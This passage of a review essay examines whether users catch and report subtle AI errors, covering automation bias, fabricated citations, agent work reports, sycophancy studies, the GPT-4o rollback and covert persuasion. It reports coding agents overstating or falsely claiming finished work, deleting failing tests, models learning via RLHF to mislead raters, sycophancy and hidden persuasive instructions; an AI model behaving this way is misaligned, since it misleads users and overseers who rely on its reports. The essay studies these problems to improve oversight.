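Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarizes a simulation closer to routine office work. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained an error or a potentially harmful omission. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

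A citation can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians an assistant that cites its sources. The errors were the model's own. The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the assistant, but in 48 cases the physician started with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

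The citations may not have caused all of that difference, because a doctor who already finds an answer persuasive may read its sources generously. But the result fits what lawyers describe. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown every year. A made-up case should be easy to catch, since anyone with a legal database can look it up. We can't calculate a detection rate from these filings, because nobody knows how many fake cases lawyers removed before filing. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders said that misleading summaries were harder to detect than fake citations. One described AI tools from the big legal publishers that cite real cases for principles those cases don't contain. A lawyer has to read the case to catch that error, which is the work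 the tool was supposed to save.

Human review can work well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human checking cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A likely reason is that the clinician checking a note was at the consultation and remembers what was said, an advantage chatbot users rarely have. Even in these notes, omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

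The evidence on laypeople is mostly indirect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most ChatGPT users thought they could generally tell whether an answer was accurate, especially on subjects they knew. One user relied partly on whether the answer was worded in a "weird way". Odd wording may have been a useful sign of error in clumsier models, but the two-hour antacid interval is worded normally.

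One remedy has partly worked in a trial with AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes an experiment with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy score and a traffic-light rating that three other AI models produced for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The experiment can't show how much the score and the traffic light each helped, and the traffic light will fail whenever the other models make the same mistake as the chatbot.

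### Do people check less as errors become rarer?

Users probably do notice when an answer is subtly wrong, though there is little direct evidence. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said they checked the system's work at first and stopped once they knew it was doing a good job. Another became careful again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

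The coding experiment included a small test of how long users stay careful after an obvious failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, compared with one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If that result is real, one correct answer was enough to end the extra care. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and the experimenters had not set out to vary the gap alone. When they pooled all the tasks, participants were no better at fixing silent defects after an obvious failure than before one.

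*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports similar evidence from a survey of 380 Indian law students. Students who had met fabricated citations several times scored 4.2 out of 5 for how much they verified AI output, compared with 2.8 for students who had met none. The paper attributes this difference to people starting to check after an error has misled them. It is equally possible that students who check more find more fabrications.

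None of these studies varied how often the AI was wrong, as a proper test would require. Their error rates were also far above those of a good current model. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 mammograms after the trust-building phase, 4 of 18 patient messages and half of the diagnostic cases. If people relax as errors become rarer, they will miss a larger share in ordinary use than they did in the laboratory. But real users may have more time and more at stake than a volunteer with a fictitious patient.

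Falling vigilance would distort user reports, leading a company to think its model had improved more than it had. Suppose a chatbot's error rate drops from 40% to 10%, roughly the improvement in Potts and Sudhof's follow-up, and users go from catching half of the errors to catching a tenth (these catch rates are invented). Out of 1,000 answers, users would have caught 200 of 400 errors before and would catch 10 of 100 now. Errors have fallen by 75%, but the number that users could report has fallen by 95%.

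### Training on human approval

The way companies train models may also make errors harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, a convincing wrong answer gets the same reward as a correct one.

Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They asked people to judge a model's answers to question-answering and programming tasks with known solutions, before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They mainly measured the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct. They calculated it only on tasks that the model got wrong both times, so that easier questions couldn't explain a change. After training,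 people accepted more of the wrong answers, even though the researchers had not asked the model to mislead anyone.

That experiment used old models, and it doesn't show how large the effect is in current products. But the incentive remains, and it also applies when an AI does the rating. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a model that simulates software environments learned to add assurances of success to its output, and its scores from an AI judge rose without any gain in accuracy.

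### When an agent describes its own work

Busy developers often read only an agent's summary of what it did. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 of these summaries from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions, and compared each with the log of the agent's actions. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 summaries, or 37%.

Most of the false claims in a separate set of 339 overstated what the agent had achieved, often alongside real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another said a fix was live and healthy, based on a health check of the previous version. A third said the to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had 10.

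Outright cheating seems to be less common. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes tests of 14 coding-agent setups on small projects, each with a shortcut that made the work look finished. In 12 runs, most setups never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, and the worst two did so twice. The tasks were short, though, and agents have more to misreport after a long session.

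Developers catch some misreporting. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work. Objections became less frequent over time, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. The study counts only problems that developers objected to in the chat, so it can't show how many they missed.

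SWE-chat appears in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' records of developers objecting to misreporting. The collection had 5,785 sessions, so there were about 21 objections per 100 sessions. But when Yang and colleagues checked one report from each of several hundred sessions, 37% of the reports contained a false or unsupported claim. A session can contain several reports, so developers probably let many such claims pass. This is only an estimate, because the two teams used different methods and some of the claims, like the to-do count, hardly mattered.

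People who have been misled before may be more alert to it. In a user study for *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants who had experienced various agent failures rated them as more noticeable than did participants who thought the failures plausible but had never experienced them. This comparison relies on self-reports, and people who experienced a failure without noticing it will say they never had one.

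Giving users the log doesn't solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. Participants shown the usual long list of steps and summaries missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster.

In the cases Yang and colleagues describe, developers often discovered a false claim because something still didn't work. One agent said it had fixed a database, but the developer restarted the server and got the same errors. When an agent deletes a failing test, that test no longer produces an error to alert the developer.

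## Do users object to flattery and manipulation, or approve of them?

Users can notice flattery and still not report it, because they judge it a good answer. The would-be restaurant owner read the chatbot's whole reply and enjoyed its praise for the plan. In such cases reporting fails at the second step of the chain, where the user judges the behavior, rather than at the first, as it does when a developer never learns that a test was deleted.

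Users' approval of flattery can be worse for the company than getting no report, as happens when they miss a wrong drug interval. Some users who enjoy flattery click the thumbs-up button. Few users ever press these buttons, but companies count the clicks and sometimes train on them, so this approval can make the next model more flattering.

### Four versions of one chatbot

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared how accurate a chatbot is with how much people like it. They made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by changing its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. They told the objective version to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, while staying respectful. The soft-sycophantic version looked for reasons the user might be right and criticized very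 gently. The hard-sycophantic version put agreement ahead of accuracy. The default version got no extra instructions.

They first ran all four through automated tests:

| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy under pressure | Cleared both sides of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
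| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different questions, so their scores aren't comparable. On the neutral questions, where no user expressed a view, the versions did about equally well, so the instructions had not made the model less knowledgeable. In the pressure test, a simulated user kept arguing against the model's answer. For the last column, the researchers used 1,591 personal conflicts, each described once from each side, and counted how often the model told both people they were not in the wrong.

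Then 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and less trustworthy than the default. On a five-point scale, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default.

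Participants did not rate the default version significantly differently from either sycophantic version. Going by these results, if a company mistakenly released the hard-sycophantic version instead of the default, accuracy under pressure would drop from about 60% to 9%, but satisfaction scores would hardly change. If it released the objective version, accuracy would rise and satisfaction scores would fall.

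But the flattery did no measurable damage in these studies. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions of the model. In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one about a wrong pair of headphones and one about noisy neighbors, and got feedback from one version. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality did not differ significantly between versions. But each version had only about 50 users per study and the emails were easy to write, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

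Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so they can't tell whether anyone would prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Their instructions changed the model's tone along with its readiness to agree. Perhaps participants didn't mind the disagreement but found the objective version cold.

### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effects of agreement and tone separately. Participants imagined themselves in a personal conflict in which most readers of an online forum had judged their side to be wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or didn't, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Those who read a reply that took their side felt more in the right and rated the reply as better. The style made no significant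 difference to either result. So people seem to like agreement even when it comes without warmth.

Most chatbots often flatter users. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that on average they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

In the most realistic of three experiments, which had 2,405 participants in total, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterward, those who had talked to a sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

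When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who used the non-sycophantic AI apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who used the sycophantic one. The people who missed out on an apology because of the flattery have the best reason to complain about it, but they never saw the conversations.

Asking users whether an answer was biased may not help, because participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The lack of a neutral reply weakens the experiments, which compared only approval with disapproval. The researchers had found that people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

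Sycophancy can also mislead without any false statement, which leaves the user no error to point to. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed this with a number puzzle. They gave 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule, while a chatbot supplied more examples. The rule was that all the numbers must be even. Suppose someone guesses that each number goes up by two. A chatbot that gives examples to fit the guess offers 8-10-12, which also fits the real rule, so the person becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

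Batista and Griffiths prove that this would happen even to a perfectly rational person who didn't know how the chatbot chose its examples. Say that after seeing some data, d₀, the person gives each possible rule h a probability p(h | d₀), and picks a guess from those probabilities. If each new example, d₁, comes from the real process, enough examples will lead the person to the truth. If the chatbot picks examples that would be typical if the guess were right, then averaged over all the guesses and examples:

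E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The left side is what people believe after the example, and the right side is what they believed before it. As a group, they have learned nothing, but each person keeps seeing examples that match their own guess and grows surer of it.

In the experiment, 29.5% of people who saw random even-number sequences found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guesses and 5.9% of those who used ordinary GPT-5.1. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so the default chatbot was about as unhelpful as one instructed to agree.

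### Thumbs-up for conversations that could mislead

These were all experiments with paid volunteers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rated their own conversations. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, were looking for conversations that could "disempower" users, meaning lead them to believe something false, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

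Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of potential. For false beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counted as severe. For actions, asking whether to send a message now counted as mild, and handing over decisions in many areas of life counted as severe.

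More than 95% of Opus's grades were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If Opus chose "moderate" where a person would have chosen "mild", the grades would be within one level, but the study would count the conversation as a problem when the person would not.

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to create false beliefs, which was the most common type of severe potential. To study approval, they used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average.

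Some transcripts also contained signs that the potential harm had occurred. Users who had adopted a false belief, for example by accepting a conspiracy theory and acting on it, still gave above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and the transcript showed signs, often regret, that the action was misaligned. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then returned to say things like "it wasn't me". So feedback buttons can pick up harm, but only if the user recognizes it and rates the conversation accordingly, which people who still hold the false belief have no reason to do.

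The ratings can't show that users like being misled. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have been grateful for some other part of it. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. They also chose to give a rating, so they may differ from the many users who never do. Some of the conversations with "potential" may have done no harm, since a person who asks a chatbot what to do sometimes gets good advice.

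Sharma and colleagues also checked whether training would reward disempowering replies. Training on human ratings often relies on a *preference model*, which predicts which of several replies people would like best. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the best. The selected replies were about as disempowering as the average reply, so in this test the preference model steered Claude neither toward disempowering replies nor away from them.

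### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which user approval helped make a model more sycophantic. While training an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed memory and how fresh the model's data was. Each change looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

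When the company tested the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare their behavior with everyone else's. These tests tracked thumbs clicks, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use, and suggested that people liked the update.

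Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. Over the weekend, OpenAI monitored early use and feedback while users posted examples in public. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects several. ChatGPT praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick" and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. Another user said that after an hour of conversation, it insisted they were a messenger from God.

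By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew the update after widespread complaints. OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on Tuesday and called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". On Wednesday, the software developer Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had contacted him about the problem. In its fuller account on Friday, May 2, OpenAI said that launching the update had been the wrong call.

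People quickly exposed the flattery in OpenAI's update, even though approval ratings had helped to cause it and to get it through testing. Testers sensed a problem before the launch, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days of releasing it.

Both readings can be right, because an average reflects all users while complaints may come from only a few. Suppose 1,000 people try the new version, and 990 are pleased and ten are alarmed. An A/B test would record a success, but the ten could start a scandal by posting their conversations online. OpenAI's tests measured whether users liked the model overall, and most probably did.

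The episode is weaker evidence that a company's own reporting channel would catch sycophancy. OpenAI says it watched user feedback over the weekend, but it does not say how much of the warning came through ChatGPT's buttons and how much from social media. The testers' warning did arrive through an internal channel, but it failed at the last step of the reporting chain because the company did not recognize what "slightly off" meant. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns like these block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

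This was also an unusually easy case. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, by OpenAI's estimate, so even a rare reaction would produce many complaints. The flattery was absurd enough to make a good screenshot. The change was also sudden, so users could compare ChatGPT with the version they had used the week before. If the same change had arrived gradually over a year, fewer people might have objected. Users reacted to a sudden increase in flattery, but Georgetown Law notes that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem before the update and remained one after OpenAI withdrew it. Georgetown Law also reports experts' warnings that future models may flatter more skillfully and be harder to catch.

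### How users catch flattery

Some users notice ordinary sycophancy. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum. They read through these and found four main ways people recognized sycophancy.

The most obvious sign of flattery is stock praise. Users learn to distrust replies that open with "Beautiful" or "Perfect", call an ordinary question brilliant, or end with another offer of help. But a developer could train the model to drop the compliments but still tell the restaurant owner that the plan was sound. Users who rely on these signs would miss the flattery, and they might even trust the new version more because it no longer sounded like a flatterer.

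Other users **test the chatbot with something they already know**. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup fed it weak business logic and bad ideas, and it supported them all. This test could catch even polished flattery if the user is sure the idea is bad. But a chatbot that flatters more skillfully might criticize the obvious flaws and go easy on the doubtful ones, where people need advice. It would then pass the test, and the user would have false confidence in the rest of its advice.

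A third check is to **compare the answer with other sources**, including books, web searches and other chatbots. Some users found that Claude or Gemini criticized work that ChatGPT had praised. This works against polished flattery if the second source is more candid. But Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy to be common, so it is quite possible that both chatbots will flatter the user, who may then take two matching opinions for independent confirmation.

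Users also compare versions of ChatGPT from memory, which is less reliable. One recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable. But OpenAI withdrew an update in April for being too agreeable, though the user may have meant a different release that month.

The fourth check is to **reverse the framing**. Users noticed that ChatGPT contradicted itself when they rephrased a question, and at least one posed as a different person to see if the answer would change. Someone who has quarreled with a roommate could describe the quarrel again while posing as the roommate. If the chatbot sides with whoever is telling the story, it is flattering them, even if its language is measured.

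This check is the most likely to catch a polished version, because it doesn't depend on the wording of the reply or on the user knowing the right answer. It also leaves two conversations that somebody else can compare, which could make it useful in a reporting tool. But it will miss many cases. In Naveed and Fain's version of the test, the default model cleared both sides in only about a quarter of the conflicts, although it was plainly sycophantic by other measures. Most importantly, the user has to be suspicious enough to try the check. They also have to start a new conversation, and probably turn off any memory feature, so that the chatbot has no record of whose side it took.

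Noshin and colleagues found these posts by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy, so almost everyone in the discussion had already recognized sycophancy, and the study can't show how many users never do. Some people in the forum, particularly those dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, wanted affirmation and valued the support. They would not see it as a failure that should be reported, and in some cases they may be right.

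### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Users might be quicker to object to a chatbot that secretly argues for its maker's political views than to one that flatters them, because flattery is at least pleasant.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 registered voters from three US states. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was told to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The other participants used the ordinary version, and 632 of them had one openly persuasive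 conversation about universal basic income at the end.

The covert arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support for a monthly payment of $1,500. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. One reason for the gap is that the covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations.

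Compared with participants who had the ordinary chatbot, the covert group agreed only slightly more that their chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). A shift of 0.13 is equivalent to about one person in eight moving up by one point. Even if all of it came from the 60% who saw the topic mentioned, their average shift was only about 0.2 points.

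A complaint channel would struggle to pick up the covert group's reaction. These users trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, but they were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company would see slightly weaker loyalty, with no explanation. Velez and colleagues could link this difference to the hidden instruction because they surveyed about 2,000 people and had a comparison group. No single user could have shown that a passing remark about basic income was part of a campaign.

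Real users might notice even less, because these participants knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. But a company that wanted a larger effect would have to argue more often or more forcefully, which would make the persuasion easier to spot. People who had the open conversation were far more likely than the comparison group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still changed their minds.

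## How many users report problems, and how useful are their reports?

The quickest way to report a bad answer is usually the thumbs-down button under it, which often opens a short form with preset reasons and a comment box. Some products have a separate "report" option for legal complaints or harmful content, and a determined user can write to customer support. Many people complain to the chatbot instead. A few problems also reach public databases, mostly through the news.

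*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with eBay, examined 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight gave users no way to send feedback on those features. When feedback forms listed preset reasons, they always included ordinary quality problems such as relevance, accuracy and tone, but only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content. A user who suspected flattery would probably have to report it under a category such as tone.

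The researchers also asked 13 eBay users to imagine a problem with an AI feature and report it through a prototype. When the problem was an unhelpful answer, participants readily used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. When it seemed more serious, some saw the buttons as a simple vote and looked instead for a reporting menu or customer support. Some wanted to tell the chatbot itself. A company that reads only its thumbs-down forms may miss some of the most serious complaints. Because the researchers told participants to report the problem, the test can't show how many would have done so unprompted.

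### Databases that depend on the news

Companies mostly keep user complaints to themselves. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) calls user complaints and bug reports "incident analogues", which companies collect without labeling them as harm. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, says that after eight years companies have not shared their incidents as hoped. One reason is liability, since an opposing lawyer would look for a frank written account of how a product hurt someone.

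Public databases rely on incidents becoming public. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that depends entirely on the press. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event, and passes on the events that involve AI. The OECD acknowledges that these are probably only a subset of all incidents, and said it was developing a way for people to submit their own. AIAAIC, another public catalog, and the AI Incident Database already accept submissions. But Sidhu and colleagues describe public databases as working primarily from media reports and public disclosures, and AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public".

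Relying on news coverage excludes most subtle misbehavior. If a chatbot gives the wrong interval for taking an antacid, the error won't make the news unless somebody is badly hurt and connects the injury to the chatbot. The sycophantic GPT-4o update did make the news, but journalists have no event to write about when the sycophancy is ordinary.

Press-based counts also depend on what editors find interesting. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's cases into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, while others decline or fluctuate. The harms themselves may have changed in the same way, but news coverage alone can't establish that.

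### How often people press the button

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured how often professional developers at Google rated the answers of an internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, a random sample of 372 regular users had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant, totaling about 36,000 turns. They pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns (0.6%), spread across about 120 conversations (2%).

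The researchers then had a language model rate the sentiment of each developer's follow-up messages. It found a negative reaction on about 7% of all turns and a positive one on about 1%, which gave the researchers more than 13 times as many signals as the buttons did. Two of the researchers labeled a sample by hand and agreed with the model on 75% of messages overall and 85% of the negative ones.

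The 0.6% figure understates people's willingness to report, because most of the answers may have been fine. A fairer test is how often people pressed a button when they had a reaction. Developers expressed positive or negative sentiment in follow-up messages on about 2,900 turns, but they also pressed a thumb button on only 32 of those, or roughly 1%. Some may have seen no point in pressing a button after typing out their annoyance.

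Ratings were also scarce at a Brussels hospital that built an AI assistant into its patient record system. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that the 28 physicians in a one-month pilot rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Over five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations and left 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of the answers. Griot and colleagues think the pilot rate was higher because the physicians had volunteered and knew they were in a study. They conclude that a hospital can't rely on ratings alone to monitor such a system.

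People respond much more often when feedback is part of the job. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial that collected feedback on each completed analysis. The trial's 11 users submitted feedback 96 times in 111 conversations. The behavior of such a small group in a study is weak evidence of how the general public would behave, but the result resembles the hospital studies in which patients described harm once researchers asked them.

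Voluntary ratings also make trends hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that, among Claude conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude's behavior may have changed, or the mix of users who rate their conversations may have changed.

### Complaints inside the conversation

Estimates of how often users give feedback in the chat itself vary widely. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 3.89% from a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 454 of 1,000 conversations from one public collection and 485 of 1,000 from another. The 2024 study included only conversations in which the user wrote more than once, and it counted a reworded request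 as feedback, which many users would not think of as a complaint.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used similar categories in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They read about 100 conversations and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. But one of their examples is a request to label the y-axis of a plot, which may just be the next step in the work.

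A company with millions of conversations would need software to find the feedback, which is difficult. When Liu, Zhang and Choi gave the task to GPT-4o-mini, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, and current models would probably do better.

Positive feedback can also be misleading. Liu, Zhang and Choi noticed that users sometimes praised a model for going along with a request it should have refused. A company that trained on praise without reading the conversations could reward the model for complying with such requests.

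Most complaints concern problems that users can easily see. Expert annotators for *WildFeedback* (2024) most often attributed users' dissatisfaction to an answer that needed revision or contained a factual error, and less often to subtler matters such as style. Users' messages also can't reveal an error that nobody noticed. Nam and colleagues warn that a user may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly incorrect, and most failed conversations contain no objection.

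### Why people stay silent

*Feedback by Design* includes interviews with 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Eleven had experience using chatbots for complex work such as coding and research. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, used them for tasks such as clothing recommendations, language learning and medical help. The study counts anything a user tells the chatbot about its answer as feedback, which is a less demanding standard than reporting a problem to the company.

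The five novices often abandoned a bad conversation because they didn't know they could give feedback. One said that ChatGPT "never asked me to". The experienced users knew they could, but they usually reworded the request and tried again. If that failed, they started a new chat, switched to another chatbot or accepted a mediocre answer and fixed it themselves. A user who fixes the answer in their own document leaves no sign in the chat that it was wrong.

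Most of the feedback was short and concerned only the latest answer. Participants described writing things like "Improve the flow", which shows that they are unhappy but gives the chatbot little guidance on how to improve. Several said they struggled to explain what was wrong. One experienced user sometimes held back feedback because they were also learning from the chatbot's answers. This is sensible, but it means the people who most need correct answers may be the least willing to question them.

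Four novices had noticed sycophancy. One said that ChatGPT "just tells me what I want to hear" and found this uncomfortable, and the other three said similar things. They had taken the first two steps of the reporting chain, noticing the behavior and disliking it, but didn't know they could take the third and report it. With only 16 volunteers, the study can't estimate how common this is, but it suggests that some sycophancy goes unreported because users don't know they can report it.

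### What the reports contain

Of the 47 ratings from the Brussels pilot, 25 were positive and 22 negative. Users most often gave a negative rating because the assistant had left something out. Only one physician reported a hallucination. The assistant had said that doctors were considering palliative care, which the notes did not mention, although the physician added that it was true.

A few of the comments were excellent. One physician agreed with the assistant that a patient needed a blood thinner, but went through its calculation of the bleeding risk item by item and explained what it had got wrong. The error was subtle because the conclusion was right and the reasoning was only partly wrong. Someone without medical training would have had no reason to object. The least useful feedback included comments such as "Not what I asked" and many ratings with no comment.

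Two of the positive ratings also came with descriptions of mistakes. One physician gave a thumbs-up but complained that the assistant had not accurately reproduced a surgical plan from a letter. Another chose "accurate information" as the reason for a positive rating, but pointed out that the advice on osteoporosis did not suit a patient taking tamoxifen. If the hospital had counted only the ratings, it would have recorded both answers as successes.

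Negative ratings often concern missing features more than wrong answers. *ClinQueryAgent* (2026), which describes an assistant for querying health data, lists 14 negative ratings from a four-month test. Six came from people who asked for something the assistant was not built to do, such as adding a new user. One came from a pharmacist who asked how many patients were prescribed a drug and got a wrong count. A company would most want to hear about this kind of error, and again it took a specialist to spot it.

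### People and monitors in the cloud

People catch failures that automated monitors miss. They reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, according to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 38.3% figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite. For the AI services, 6.6% of human reports were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of reports from monitors. But engineers had to pass 14.3% of the human reports to a different team, compared with 9.3% of those from monitors, and the human reports took longer to resolve.

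This is limited evidence for user reports because "people" includes both Microsoft's engineers and its customers, and the study doesn't separate the two. The human share may also fall as monitoring improves, since many of the services were still in development or preview and used monitors adapted from other kinds of software.

Most of the incidents were also unlike subtle misbehavior. Of the severe cases Chen and colleagues examined in detail, about half involved slow or failing services and 35.7% involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, including low-quality answers and broken content filters. Users often reported these, but a severe drop in quality is much easier to notice than one wrong interval in a fluent answer.

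Nor is the 38.3% a capture rate, because the data leave out the failures that both people and monitors missed.

### What a report is worth once someone has noticed

The best evidence for the value of user reports comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had another model plant four kinds of error in them:

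- It **swapped cause and effect**, so that raising interest rates caused high inflation.
- It **removed a crucial detail**. A command to delete inactive accounts from a database lost its condition and would have deleted every account.
- It **replaced a name** with a related but wrong one, such as one programming library for another.
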